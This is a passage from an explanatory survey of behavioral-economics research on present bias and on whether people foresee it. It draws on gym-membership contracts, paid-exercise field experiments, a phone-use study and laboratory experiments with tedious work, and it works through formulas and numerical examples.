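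Forgetting to cancel explains why people who have stopped going remain members, and why this happens less with a contract that expires. It doesn't explain why they overpaid in the first months, while they were still going. DellaVigna and Malmendier add that people who knew they were forgetful would avoid automatic renewal, yet most chose it. But people overrate their memories, which weakens this argument. *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson, 2014) cites an earlier experiment by Ericson in which participants' choices implied at least a 75 percent chance that they would remember to claim a payment, but only about half claimed it. Ericson also points out that procrastination gives people more time to forget. Some of the 60-day delay could therefore be forgetting, in which case a β of 0.7 overstates the present bias needed to explain it.

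Sales pressure probably played some part. The clubs earned more from monthly members who came rarely than they would have from selling them passes, so staff had an incentive to steer people toward the monthly contract. For the 2004 draft, DellaVigna and Malmendier sent 11 people to one of the clubs to find the cheapest way to go three or four times a month, and let them keep whatever they saved from a $90 budget. Seven came back with a pay-per-visit option and four with the monthly contract. Some salespeople seemed reluctant to mention the pay-per-visit option.

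But people who knew the alternative overpaid too. One health insurer offered its members, in the same listing, 20 percent off a flat-fee contract or visits at $6 each. The 1,566 who took the monthly contract paid an average of $10.31 a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier list sales pressure in their summary table as a possible reason members stayed past a year, but in the text they call it unlikely because staff can also press annual members to renew. Sales pressure also would not explain the optimism of people interviewed in a mall.

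Deliberate self-commitment is the rival explanation that matters most for the study of naivete, because it assumes the same present bias with full awareness. Suppose a gym visit brings later health benefits worth $40, and the effort it takes on a given day is equally likely to be anything from $20 to $80. With a β of 0.7, a member goes when the effort is below $28, which happens about four times a month. If they also had to pay $10 at each visit, they would never go, because the effort would have to be below $18. On a monthly contract, their four visits bring $160 of benefits for about $96 of effort, so a sophisticated person would be right to pay a monthly fee of $60, or $15 a visit.

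A high price per visit is thus compatible with perfect self-knowledge. The slow canceling counts against this explanation, since sophisticated people would cancel within a couple of weeks. Still, some members may have been sophisticated and overpaid on purpose, while others were naive and canceled late. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that members who paid more per visit also tended to cancel later, as one would expect if a single trait caused both. But the correlation was only about 0.19, and people who don't much care about $80 a month would show the same pattern.

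### Naivete or general optimism

A naive member in the same example expects to go whenever the effort is below $40, or ten times a month. They also choose a $60 monthly fee over paying $10 a visit, and go four times. A third person, who has no present bias but underestimates the effort of every visit by $12, makes the same choice and goes equally often. They think the effort ranges from $20 to $80, but it ranges from $32 to $92.

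| Member | Expected visits | Actual visits | Expected price per visit | Actual price per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 4 | 4 | $15 | $15 |
| Naive | 10 | 4 | $6 | $15 |
| No present bias, underestimates effort | 10 | 4 | $6 | $15 |

The club's records would be identical for the sophisticated member, the naive member and the optimist. Members' forecasts of their own attendance would identify the sophisticated one, but even matching those forecasts to the attendance records wouldn't distinguish the naive member from the optimist.

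Optimism about exercise would not explain the slow canceling unless people also believed that canceling would be easier later. DellaVigna and Malmendier call this combination overestimated future efficiency, meaning that people overrate their ability to get worthwhile things done, and they accept that it would produce the same findings as naivete. In the 2004 draft they suggested that demand for commitment could separate the two, since partially naive people want help binding themselves and people who only overrate their efficiency don't. They offered the use of personal trainers as arguable evidence of such demand. But people also hire trainers to learn how to exercise, and a fully naive person wouldn't want commitment either.

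The distinction affects which remedy would help. By the long-run criterion, the naive member in the example skips six visits a month that are worth the effort, so an incentive to exercise could make them better off. The optimist already goes as often as they should and needs only a cheaper contract.

The Montreal study gives some evidence that self-control is involved. Garon and colleagues asked new members whether they tended to postpone training or had trouble keeping it up. Those who reported such problems went to the gym about 20 percent less than the others over the following year, but had forecast nearly as many visits when they joined. General optimism alone would not produce that difference, although people with unpredictable jobs or small children might also report trouble keeping up their training.

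## Field experiments that compare forecasts with conduct

Garon and colleagues matched new members' forecasts to their attendance, but only under the gyms' ordinary terms. Other researchers have also paid people to attend, varied the payment at random, and asked them to forecast their attendance at each level of payment. The researchers can then compare these forecasts with attendance records. How often people would like to go is harder to measure, but researchers can infer it from what people will give up for an incentive that would make them go more.

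A sophisticated person's forecast should match their actual attendance, while a naive person's should match how often they would like to go. If the forecast, actual attendance and desired attendance all differ, the person is probably partially naive.

### A month of paid exercise

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they didn't regularly go to a gym. They offered a random half $100 for going to the campus gym twice a week for four weeks. An earlier experiment by Charness and Gneezy had made nearly the same offer and found that people kept going more often after the money stopped.

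Just before and just after the paid month, both groups forecast their attendance for five later weeks, without payment and with a coupon worth $1, $2, $3, $5 or $7 a visit. They also chose between each coupon and various sums of cash, which showed how much they valued the coupon. At the end, Acland and Levy surprised each participant with one of the coupons, which let the researchers compare forecasts with attendance with and without a coupon.

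The 111 people in the final sample attended far less often than they expected. Forecasts made before the month were 2.5 to 5.5 times actual attendance, and forecasts made after it were 2 to 4 times actual attendance. People also overestimated how much they would respond to money, expecting a $7 coupon to add 3.7 visits a week when it added 2.4.

The $100 offer created a small habit. About 80 percent of the paid group made all eight visits. In the eight weeks after the paid month, the offer raised their attendance by 0.19 visits a week, roughly doubling it. After the winter break, the groups no longer differed significantly.

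Acland and Levy use this habit to look for projection bias separately from naivete. Naive people overestimate their attendance whether or not anyone has paid them, so naivete should affect both groups' forecasts in the same way. Only the paid group acquired a habit. If they had foreseen it, they would have included it in their forecasts before the month, and those forecasts would then have changed by as much as the control group's. The control group lowered its forecasts for weeks without a coupon by about 0.4 visits a week, while the paid group hardly changed theirs. The paid group seems not to have foreseen the habit, as projection bias would predict.

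The evidence for projection bias is weaker than the evidence that people overestimated their attendance. The difference of 0.4 visits is imprecise, and it appears only in forecasts for weeks without a coupon. In weeks with a coupon, the paid group didn't go more than the control group, so they had no habit to overlook. People may also have foreseen the habit but doubted they would complete the month, or they may have found the gym more pleasant than they expected or made friends there.

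Some of the overestimation may not come from present bias. Forecasts fell during the month even in the control group. Acland and Levy found nearly the same fall when they compared only forecasts made five weeks ahead, which suggests that the main reason was not that the forecasted weeks had come closer. They suggest that people start a semester expecting more free time than they will have. In an earlier draft, they fitted a model in which the errors came from naivete and projection bias. It implied that people anticipated about a third of their present bias and only 6 percent of the habit, but they acknowledge that these estimates required strong assumptions.

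On average, people valued the coupons at slightly less than they expected to earn from them. Acland and Levy took this as a sign that people saw no benefit in being pushed to exercise. But the extra visits take effort, so someone might welcome the push and still value the coupon at less than its expected earnings. To tell whether people want the push, a researcher has to know what the coupon would be worth to someone who saw no need to be pushed.

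### The behavior-change premium

Carrera, Royer and colleagues worked out that benchmark in *Who Chooses Commitment* (2019). Suppose someone expects to go to the gym 8 times in the next four weeks if paid p dollars a visit, and a researcher offers to raise the payment by a small amount, dp. If the person still makes 8 visits, they earn 8dp more.

The raise may also lead them to go a little more often. But someone who expects no present bias already plans to make every visit that is worth the effort at p, so any extra visits were just short of worthwhile before the raise. For example, if a visit takes $10.01 of effort and brings $10 of benefits, raising the payment by 2 cents makes it worthwhile, but the person gains only 1 cent from it. For a small raise these gains are negligible, so the raise is worth 8dp.

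The extra visits matter more to someone who expects to have present bias. Let b be the later health benefit of a visit, in dollars. This person expects to go only when the effort is below β̂(b + p). The visits that a raise would add therefore take about β̂(b + p) of effort and bring b + p of benefits, a net gain of (1 − β̂)(b + p) each. Write a(p) for the number of visits the person expects to make, and w(p) for the largest sure sum they would give up to be paid p per visit. Then

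w′(p) = a(p) + (1 − β̂)(b + p)a′(p)

where w′(p) and a′(p) are the rates at which w and a rise with the payment. The last term is the behavior-change premium, the amount a person would pay for an incentive because it changes what they will do later. If β̂ is 1, the premium is zero.

In practice, researchers raise the payment by whole dollars and use the average of the forecasts at the old and new payments as the benchmark. Suppose someone expects 8 visits at $2 and 9 visits at $3. If they expect no present bias, the raise is worth about $8.50 to them. If their β̂ is 0.8 and b is $10, the extra visit is worth $2.50 more than the effort it takes (0.2 × $12.50), so the raise is worth about $11.

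The premium depends on what people expect to do, not on what they do. A fully naive person who expects 8 visits and makes 3 has a premium of zero, and so does someone without present bias who is bad at forecasting. A positive premium is therefore evidence that people know about their present bias. Comparing their forecasts with their attendance then shows roughly how much of that bias they fail to anticipate.

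### Forecasts at $0 to $12 a visit

Carrera and colleagues ran their experiment with 1,248 members of a fitness center affiliated with a private university in the American Midwest. Members forecast how many times they would visit over the next four weeks if they were paid nothing and if they were paid $1, $2, $3, $5, $7 or $12 a visit. For each payment, they also stated the guaranteed sum they would consider just as good.

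The researchers then picked one question at random for each member and compared the stated sum with a randomly drawn amount. Members whose sum was higher got the payment per visit, and the others got the drawn amount, which gave members a reason to state the sum honestly. The drawn amount was almost always $7 or less, below nearly everyone's stated sum, so chance alone decided what almost all members earned per visit.

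| Average visits in four weeks | No payment | $7 a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 7.2 | 13.3 |
| Forecast | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Wanted, according to the fitted model | about 13 | about 19 |

The $7 payment added about six visits, almost exactly as members had predicted. But they overestimated their attendance by more than four visits, with or without the payment. Without it, they forecast 11.5 visits, well above the 6.9 they had averaged in the previous four weeks.

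Members also had a positive behavior-change premium. They expected to earn about $12.92 from a payment of $1 a visit but would have given up $18.30 to get it. Social pressure to accept an incentive may explain some of the first dollar's appeal, so Carrera and colleagues prefer to measure the premium on increases beyond $1. It averaged $1.20 for each additional dollar per visit. Members expected each of these dollars to add 0.67 visits, so they were willing to pay about $1.78 for each extra visit by their future selves.

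Individual answers were noisy, and a third of the measured premiums were negative. The averages seem more trustworthy because, as the theory predicts, the average premium was close to zero among members who didn't expect the payments to change how often they went.

To estimate β and β̂, Carrera and colleagues assume that the effort of a visit varies randomly from day to day. The size of the premium mainly determines β̂, and the gap between forecasts and attendance determines how far β is below β̂. They estimate a β of 0.55, a β̂ of 0.84 and a health benefit of $9.66 a visit. Members therefore anticipated about 36 percent of their present bias. β was 0.38 for members whose recent attendance was below the median and 0.68 for those above it, but both groups anticipated the same share of their bias.

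Carrera and colleagues also list estimates of β and β̂ from five other studies. Three of them, on mosquito nets, hypertension in India and quitting smoking, imply that people anticipated between 32 and 45 percent of their present bias. In the other two, the share was about 88 percent among payday borrowers and close to zero in a laboratory experiment with unpleasant tasks.

### Telling people that they overestimate

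Before making any forecasts, a random half of the members received information about past attendance. In the first wave, they saw a graph of their own visits over the previous 20 weeks. The graph had no effect on their forecasts. In the next two waves, members also had to estimate their average weekly visits while looking at the graph, and they read that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week.

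The fuller version of the information lowered members' forecasts, though not all the way to their actual attendance. The estimated β̂ was 0.86 for members who received no information and 0.78 for those who received the fuller version. The share of their present bias that members anticipated rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

The result also helps show whether people are naive about present bias or just underestimate the effort of exercising, a question that gym contracts left open. Someone who only underestimates the effort should lower their forecast when they learn that people's forecasts tend to be too high, but they have no reason to pay more for a push to exercise. The fuller information, however, raised the average premium by $1.36 per dollar, from $0.66 among members who received no information. The estimates of β and b were almost the same in both groups, as expected if the information changed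 only people's awareness.

This is good evidence that self-control accounts for part of the forecasting error, but weaker evidence that it accounts for all of it. The 95 percent confidence interval for β in the informed group runs from 0.47 to 0.62, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the groups. If members missed some visits because of busy days they hadn't foreseen, their β is higher than 0.55, and they anticipated more than 36 percent of their present bias.

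### Contracts to exercise more, and less

Economists often treat demand for commitment contracts as a sign of sophistication, since only someone who expects to lapse has a reason to bind themselves. Carrera and colleagues tested this by offering gym members a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they made at least 8, 12 or 16 visits in four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more than the guaranteed one. They also offered members the same choice with the condition reversed, so that it required fewer than 8, 12 or 16 visits.

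| Threshold | Chose the contract for more visits | Chose the contract for fewer visits | Of those who chose "more", also chose "fewer" | Estimated average loss from choosing "more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% | $7.91 |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% | $18.69 |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% | $10.51 |

Demand for contracts to exercise more is weaker evidence of widespread sophistication than it seems. About a third of members also chose to be paid only if they stayed away, and almost half of those who chose a contract for more visits also chose the opposite contract at the same threshold. A desire for self-control can't explain choosing both. The contracts did change behavior, however. Carrera and colleagues gave some members the 12-visit contract at random, and it raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it.

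Members don't seem to have misread the offers. Those who expected to exercise frequently gave themselves a better chance of meeting the target for more visits and a worse chance of meeting the one for fewer. Leaving out people who failed an attention or comprehension check, or who turned down free money, barely changed the results. Carrera and colleagues think people found the contracts hard to evaluate or felt some pressure to say yes.

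Even random mistakes can make an unpopular contract look more popular than it is. Suppose only 5 percent of people want a contract, and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing the wrong option. Then 14 percent of people choose it, including 4.5 percent who want it and 9.5 percent who don't. The behavior-change premium has an advantage here because it is a stated sum of money, and random errors in such sums tend to cancel out across people.

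Sophisticated people may not want such contracts anyway. Suppose someone has one chance to make a gym visit worth $8 in later health, and the effort is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. With a β̂ of 0.8, they expect to go if the effort is below $6.40. Binding themselves to go regardless would also make them go when the effort is between $6.40 and $8, for an expected gain of 13 cents, and when it is between $8 and $10, for an expected loss of 20 cents, so they are better off free to skip. A penalty for skipping wouldn't help either, because they would either sometimes pay it or always have to go.

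Greater awareness of present bias can reduce demand for commitment contracts, because people who expect to lapse expect to miss the target and lose the money. In the experiment, the fuller information lowered the share choosing contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points. Members who overestimated their attendance the most were more likely to choose these contracts, and the premium was only weakly related to these choices. Choosing a commitment contract was therefore a poor indicator of whether a member of this gym was sophisticated.

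The losses in the table are estimated from the fitted model using the long-run criterion. They arise partly because some people who choose a contract miss the target and forfeit the $80. In the experiment, about 35 percent of the people who wanted and received the 12-visit contract missed its target. People with present bias also tend to put off visits early in the four weeks and then have to go on difficult days near the end.

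Somebody else keeps the forfeited money, so it isn't lost to society. If only health benefits and effort count, offering the 12-visit contract produces a gain of $1.21 per member. But paying everyone $1.90 a visit would raise attendance by the same amount and produce a gain of $4.39, because it spreads the extra visits more evenly across people and days.

Carrera and colleagues warn that other contracts might do better, and that people might choose more carefully if more money were at stake. Their criticism still applies to much of the earlier research. Only 17 of the 33 studies they found on how many people accept commitment contracts mentioned explanations such as confusion or social pressure.

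### New gym members

Many of the same researchers also studied new gym members in *Can financial incentives help people trying to establish new habits* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018). They built the experiment into the gym's enrollment procedure, so it covered new members in general, not just people who had volunteered for a study of exercise. The 690 participants planned to go three times a week. Without an incentive, they averaged about two visits in the first week and only one a week by the end of the second month.

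The incentive groups could earn $30, $60 or an item worth about $30 by attending at least nine times in the first six weeks. The control group got $30 regardless of attendance. The incentives had small effects on attendance during the six weeks and none afterward. The $60 incentive worked little better than the $30 one.

Carrera and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may have weakened the incentives. Someone who plans three visits a week expects to make 18 in six weeks, twice the number required, so they may see no reason to make a special effort at the start. By the time they realize they are falling behind, the target may be hard to reach. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but the possibility gives incentive designers a reason to consider paying for each visit.

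### Phone use

Forecasts were much more accurate in an experiment on phone use than in the gym experiment by Carrera and colleagues, where unpaid forecasts were about 60 percent too high. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults through ads on Facebook and Instagram. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and participants repeatedly forecast their use over the next three weeks. The control group underestimated its use by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent.

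The error seems to be small because participants foresaw most of the effect of their present bias, not because they had little of it. Allcott and colleagues let a random group set daily limits on their apps, most of which they couldn't immediately override. Without being paid to, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept using them for the 12 weeks of the experiment. The option reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day. If that is the full effect of present bias, participants foresaw roughly 16 of the 22 minutes, or about 70 percent. If the limits removed only part of the effect, they foresaw an even larger share.

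These limits are better evidence of awareness than the gym contracts. Allcott and colleagues point out that people repeatedly chose and kept the limits, while the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar offer. People who used the limits more also tended to report more trouble controlling their phone use. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits.

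Another group earned $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, and was still 19 minutes lower in the following three weeks. Unlike the new exercisers at Berkeley, they predicted this lasting effect accurately, but they hardly considered it when deciding what to do. They knew about the bonus three weeks in advance and could have made it easier to earn by cutting down early, yet they cut down by at most 12 percent of what the model would predict for people who took the habit fully into account.

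It isn't clear why people predicted their phone use so much better than their gym attendance. Allcott and colleagues reminded people of their recent phone use before each forecast, but showing gym members a graph of their past visits made no difference to their forecasts. Phone use also takes no planning, while a late meeting or bad weather can prevent a gym visit. But Carrera and colleagues found that gym attendance was fairly stable too, so members could have predicted it much better by repeating last month's figure.

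### Selected samples and unpaid forecasts

Random assignment lets researchers measure the effect of a payment or of information on participants, but it doesn't make the participants typical. Acland and Levy deliberately chose people who rarely exercised. Carrera and colleagues' gym members volunteered after seeing an email or a flyer, and almost half had an advanced degree. The phone users agreed to install a tracking app early in the coronavirus pandemic. People who join such a study may be more worried about their phone use than others, and so more aware of it. Even the trial that enrolled new gym members as they joined covered only people who had just decided to exercise more, when their hopes were probably highest.

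In the two coupon and payment experiments, people earned nothing for forecasting their attendance accurately. Carrera and colleagues left out such a reward on purpose, because it would have changed the behavior they wanted people to predict. With a reward for accuracy, someone who expects to lapse could forecast 12 visits instead of 8 to give themselves a reason to go 12 times, so a high forecast might be a sign of sophistication.

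There is some evidence that people took the unpaid forecasts seriously. In both experiments, what people would give up for a payment was closely related to how often they said they would go. But their forecasts may still have partly reflected their hopes, which would make them look more naive than they are. Suppose a member expects 8 visits, says 10, and makes 7. The gap between forecast and attendance is then three visits instead of one. The behavior-change premium is also too low, because the researcher subtracts $10 instead of $8 from what the member would pay for an extra dollar a visit. If the member would pay $9, the measured premium is −$1 instead of $1.

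## Laboratory experiments with tedious work

When a gym member misses a visit, a researcher can't easily tell a lapse in self-control from a bad day. Laboratory experiments remove some of that doubt by giving everyone the same dull job at every session, for a wage the researcher sets. Economists call such a job a real-effort task, and a typical one is transcribing rows of Greek letters. Participants say in advance how much work they want to do on a certain date, predict what they will choose when it arrives, and then choose again on the day.

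### Why work and not money

Experiments on impatience used to offer people a smaller sum now or a larger one later, but the choice can depend on whether people can save and borrow. Suppose someone can have $20 today or $21 in a week. If they can borrow at 20 percent a year, borrowing $20 for a week costs about 8 cents, so they should take the $21 however strong their present bias is. A sophisticated person might choose the later payment to keep the money out of reach until then.

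*How soon is now?* describes this objection and the usual defense, which is that participants consider each payment in isolation, as if they had to spend it when it arrived. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) found evidence against that defense. They had the same people divide both money and work between dates, and estimated a β of 0.89 for work and 0.99 for money. The estimate for money was not significantly different from 1, but people who treated each payment as if they had to spend it immediately should have shown present bias over money too.

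Participants cannot save or borrow hours of transcription as they can money, but they can rearrange the rest of their day, for example by transcribing tonight and leaving the laundry until tomorrow. Cheung and colleagues, in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, call this the real-effort counterpart of the problem with money. Such rearranging makes immediate work feel less burdensome, so these experiments may understate present bias.

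### How the design measures β and β̂

Participants usually receive all their pay after the last session, so the pay is always in the future when they choose. Suppose a participant earns w for each task, and C(e) is the displeasure of doing e tasks in one session, measured in the same units as pay. With δ at 1, they choose e to maximize

βwe − βC(e) when planning for a later date

βwe − C(e) when choosing on the day.

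When participants choose in advance how much to work, β discounts the effort and the pay equally, so it doesn't affect their choice. They plan to stop when the effort of one more task equals its pay, C′(e) = w. On the day of the work, β discounts only the pay, so they stop when C′(e) = βw. They predict that choice using the β they expect to have, β̂, so they expect to stop when C′(e) = β̂w.

For example, suppose a participant with a β of 0.8 and a β̂ of 0.9 earns 20 cents a task. The effort of the first task is equivalent to losing half a cent, the effort of the second to losing one cent, and so on.

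| Answer | Value of 20 cents of pay | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made a week earlier | 20 cents | 40 |
| Forecast of the choice on the day | 18 cents | 36 |
| Choice on the day | 16 cents | 32 |

The drop from 40 to 32 tasks identifies β, and the drop from 40 to the forecast of 36 identifies β̂. This participant expects half of the drop, and so anticipates half of their present bias. A naive participant would forecast 40 tasks and a sophisticated one 32.

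The share of tasks that people drop generally doesn't equal 1 − β, because it also depends on how quickly the work becomes unpleasant. Researchers therefore ask about several wages. If this participant would plan 32 tasks at 16 cents, then having to do the work immediately has the same effect as a 20 percent pay cut. Offering several wages also provides the kind of monetary measure that Strack and Taubinsky recommend.

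For each date, the researcher randomly picks one of the choices a participant made for that date, including those made weeks earlier, and the participant has to do the amount of work chosen. This gives participants a reason to answer honestly.

### Two experiments that found almost no awareness

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) followed 100 participants for seven weeks. At various wages, participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a β of about 0.83. The difference was similar for every future date, as the β-δ formula predicts.

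Participants hardly foresaw the change. The pooled estimates of β̂ were 1.00 to 1.01, so on average they expected no present bias. One version of the paper's abstract reports, from estimates for individual participants, that people understood 9 to 18 percent of their present bias. The published abstract puts the share at no more than 24 percent. Someone who planned 100 tasks but would choose 89 on the day would therefore have expected to choose about 98 or 99, or perhaps 97 at the top of the published range.

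Augenblick and Rabin also found projection bias. Participants wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when they decided just after finishing some work than when they decided just before, even though being tired today is no reason to want less work next week.

*Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) adapts the formula of Loewenstein and colleagues to work. Let D(e) be the displeasure of working for a time e, so that D′(e) is the displeasure of the next minute. A person who has already worked for a time s predicts the total displeasure of a future session as

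(1 − α)D(e) + αD′(s)e

where α is again the degree of projection bias. Suppose the 40th minute of a session causes 40 units of displeasure, the 50th causes 50, and so on, and α is 0.3. Someone who hasn't started working expects the 40th minute of next week's session to cause 28 units. Someone who has just worked for 50 minutes expects it to cause 43.

A researcher could mistake this for naivete, so the better experiments either vary the timing of each question relative to the work or hold it fixed.

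Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, used a similar design and asked participants about other people as well as themselves. Fedyk's 2016 draft describes the procedure. In each one-minute round, characters appeared one at a time on an otherwise empty screen, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw an asterisk. Participants logged in once a week for four weeks and did 5, 10 or 15 compulsory rounds. Fedyk randomized this number to account for projection bias. Participants then chose how many extra rounds to do, from 0 to 70, at wages of 10 to 30 cents a round. They had to do the extra rounds right away, with at most 15 minutes of breaks.

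The 198 people who finished all four weeks chose an average of 30.0 rounds in advance and 26.5 on the day. In the published estimates, β is 0.82 and participants expected their own β to be 1.03, so they showed no awareness of their bias. But they expected other participants to have a β of 0.87.

By that estimate, people anticipated about 72 percent of other people's present bias and none of their own. In the draft, their forecasts about others were less accurate, predicting a fall of about 1.4 rounds when the actual fall was about 3.3. By either figure, participants understood that other people put off dull work, and they would have predicted their own behavior better if they had assumed they were typical. They had seen data on how participants in a pilot study felt about the task, which may have helped them judge other people.

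Fedyk also found that the difference between people's beliefs about themselves and about others was related to optimism that they would enjoy the task more and have more free time than others. As with the gym data, some of the apparent naivete could therefore be general optimism. People who try the task beforehand learn how dull it is, but not how busy the rest of their week will be.

The results from Augenblick and Rabin count somewhat against optimism about free time as the explanation. People should know more about a week that is about to start than about one a month away, so if this optimism fully explained the results, they should gradually choose less work as the date gets closer. Participants instead chose much less work for the present than for every later date. But people may learn much of what will fill a day only on the day itself.

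### Separating work from pay

Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, object that the standard design uses a single β for both effort and pay. If people discount future effort more than future money, the same forecasts can have a different interpretation. Here βₑ is the discount on delayed effort, βₘ is the discount on delayed pay, and β̂ₑ and β̂ₘ are the values people expect to have. When the pay always comes later, the weights are as follows.

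| Answer | Weight on pay | Weight on effort | Pay relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a later day | βₘ | βₑ | βₘ/βₑ |
| Choice on the day | βₘ | 1 | βₘ |
| Forecast of the choice on the day | β̂ₘ | 1 | β̂ₘ |
| Forecast of tomorrow's choice for the day after | β̂ₘ | β̂ₑ | β̂ₘ/β̂ₑ |

If effort and money share one β, the entries for the first three answers in the last column become 1, β and β̂, as in the standard design. If they don't, a forecast of the choice on the day depends only on β̂ₘ and can't be used to measure β̂ₑ. Suppose someone has no present bias over money and knows it, but has a βₑ of 0.8. They correctly forecast how much work they will choose on the day, whatever they believe about βₑ, so a researcher who assumes a shared β would call them fully sophisticated.

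Cerrone and colleagues therefore also asked for the last forecast in the table. They ran their experiment over three consecutive days on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone received their money on the evening of the third day, so pay was in the future on the first two days and nearly immediate on the third. This let the researchers estimate βₘ separately. For each day, participants chose to do between 3 and 13 transcription "jobs", at 1 to 9 pence a job. The first job took one transcription, the second took two, and so on, so 13 jobs took 91 transcriptions in total.

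Participants chose 14 percent fewer transcriptions for the same day than for a future day, but predicted a difference of 10 percent. Depending on the version of the model, their present bias parameter for effort (βₑ) was 0.70 to 0.79 and their belief about it (β̂ₑ) was 0.80 to 0.88, so they anticipated 57 to 67 percent of their present bias over effort. For money, the average bias was close to zero, and about as many people favored the future as the present.

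The estimates are imprecise because the main analysis includes only 80 people. Of the 108 who answered everything, the researchers dropped 7 who never varied their answers and 21 whose answers most often broke basic rules, such as working at least as much for a higher wage. In the version of the model with a β̂ₑ of 0.80, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 1.07, which includes both full sophistication, at 0.70, and full naivete, at 1. In a simpler comparison, participants did predict some gap between same-day and later work, but the predicted and actual gaps did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

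At the individual level, β and β̂ over effort correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.24 to 0.28 for Augenblick and Rabin's participants. Part of the correlation may be mechanical, since the same answers about same-day work help determine both numbers. Roughly three quarters of participants correctly predicted the direction of their bias, including 20 of 77 who preferred, as they had expected, to do more work today than later.

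The objection to a shared β is algebraically sound, but it doesn't explain why earlier experiments found so little awareness of present bias. When Cerrone and colleagues imposed a shared β on their own data, participants looked more aware of their bias than they did without that assumption. The estimates were 0.71 for β and 0.74 for β̂, which would mean that participants anticipated about 90 percent of their bias.

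It is also doubtful that people have no present bias over what they buy with their pay. Participants earned about 35 pence a day from their chosen work and probably didn't spend it on the third evening. If they always spent it later, paying them that day made no difference, and the βₘ near 1 shows only that the date of a small payment doesn't matter. In that case the standard design was right to apply β to pay throughout, and the relevant comparison is between the same-day work people forecast and the same-day work they chose. The two were close in this experiment, so participants may have been even more sophisticated than the main estimates suggest.

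Separate discount factors for effort and money also have an odd consequence for welfare. If people discount future effort but not future money, they give effort too little weight when they plan ahead, but give both full weight on the day of the work. The long-run criterion would therefore favor the choice made that day over the plan, and someone who does less than they planned would be correcting a mistake.

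### Why measured awareness differs

Cerrone and colleagues suggest that forecasting is easier when sessions are a day apart than when they are a week apart. People know more about tomorrow than about a week from now, so some apparent naivete in the longer experiments could come from people being busier than they expected. The three-day experiment found a stronger present bias than the longer ones, even though a shorter gap might be expected to reduce measured bias if tomorrow still feels partly like the present.

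How researchers ask for forecasts may matter more. Fedyk's participants chose an amount of work for a future date and, on the same screen, predicted what they would choose when the date came. Someone who had just typed 30 as their choice may have typed 30 again as their prediction without much thought. Cerrone and colleagues had participants do the day's transcriptions between choosing and predicting, which would weaken that tendency. But participants were then more tired when they predicted, so projection bias could have lowered their forecasts and hidden some overoptimism about how much they would do. It should have affected forecasts for both days, though, leaving the predicted gap between them largely intact.

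Reminders don't explain the difference. Augenblick and Rabin reminded participants of their earlier predictions before the final choice, while the other two experiments didn't. A reminder should encourage people to stick to their predictions, which would make those predictions look more accurate, yet Augenblick and Rabin found very little awareness of present bias.

Bonuses for accuracy don't seem to explain it either. Fedyk paid a random half of participants 10 to 40 cents for each correct prediction about a choice that took effect and paid the other half nothing for accuracy, and the results were similar. Cerrone and colleagues offered 20 pence if one randomly chosen prediction was within two jobs of the actual choice, and about 87 percent of predictions were that close. The bonuses were small because a large one could turn a prediction into a commitment device.

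The samples also differed. Fedyk recruited through a laboratory at Harvard, while people on Prolific regularly decide how much tedious work to do for small sums and may have learned from this how they behave. Nobody has tested this explanation across the experiments. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann look for learning more directly in *Learning about One's Self* by asking participants for predictions before each of two work dates.

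Chance is also a plausible explanation, because the confidence interval for β̂ₑ in the three-day experiment includes the values near 1 that Augenblick and Rabin found. The evidence that participants had little awareness of their present bias comes from two larger experiments that ran for weeks. A single experiment with 80 people is not enough to overturn that evidence, though it does show that the result may depend on the procedure.

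### Finishing a whole task

In these experiments, participants choose how much work to do. But many everyday lapses involve a job that someone has to do only once, like the report in the four-Saturdays example. An experiment at Simon Fraser University in Canada studied a one-time job using Freeman's method, which compares what the same person does when given different sets of options.

Participants had to transcribe a batch of lines on one of two or three days. The batch size depended on the day and might be 16 lines on the first day, 20 on the second and 25 on the third. Each day they chose only between "today" and "not today," and they could commit themselves only by doing the work. To finish the experiment and earn $25, they also had to log in on all four days and transcribe one line each time, whether or not they had already done the batch. Putting off the work therefore didn't require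 an extra login.

Most people chose to do the tedious work early. When there were only two possible days, they chose the earlier one 78 percent of the time, and 52 percent of the time even when waiting would have meant fewer lines. Sophistication can't explain this, because with only two days there is no later delay to prevent. To fit such choices, the β-δ formula needs a β above 1, which is the opposite of present bias.

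Of the 82 people who completed the experiment, 50 were time consistent in every test, and 29 of those always took the first day when they could. So few people reversed their choices that the experiment reveals little about naivete.

People may find it a burden to have a job still to do, however small, so they finish it early even if it takes a little longer. Dividing work between dates doesn't remove that burden, because someone who does more tonight still has next week's session to do. Another possibility is that people like to get started. However, the whole experiment took each participant less than an hour over four days, and people may treat a tax return or a thesis differently from a few lines of Greek.

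### Choices that are certain to count

Picking one choice at random gives people a reason to answer honestly, but it also means that any one choice probably won't count. In *Temptation* (2025), Reddinger argues that this weakens present bias. In an earlier experiment that Reddinger describes, Keren and Roelofsma asked people to choose between hypothetical payments of $50 immediately and $55 in four weeks. When both payments were certain, 82 percent chose the $50, but only 39 percent did when each payment had an even chance of being made.

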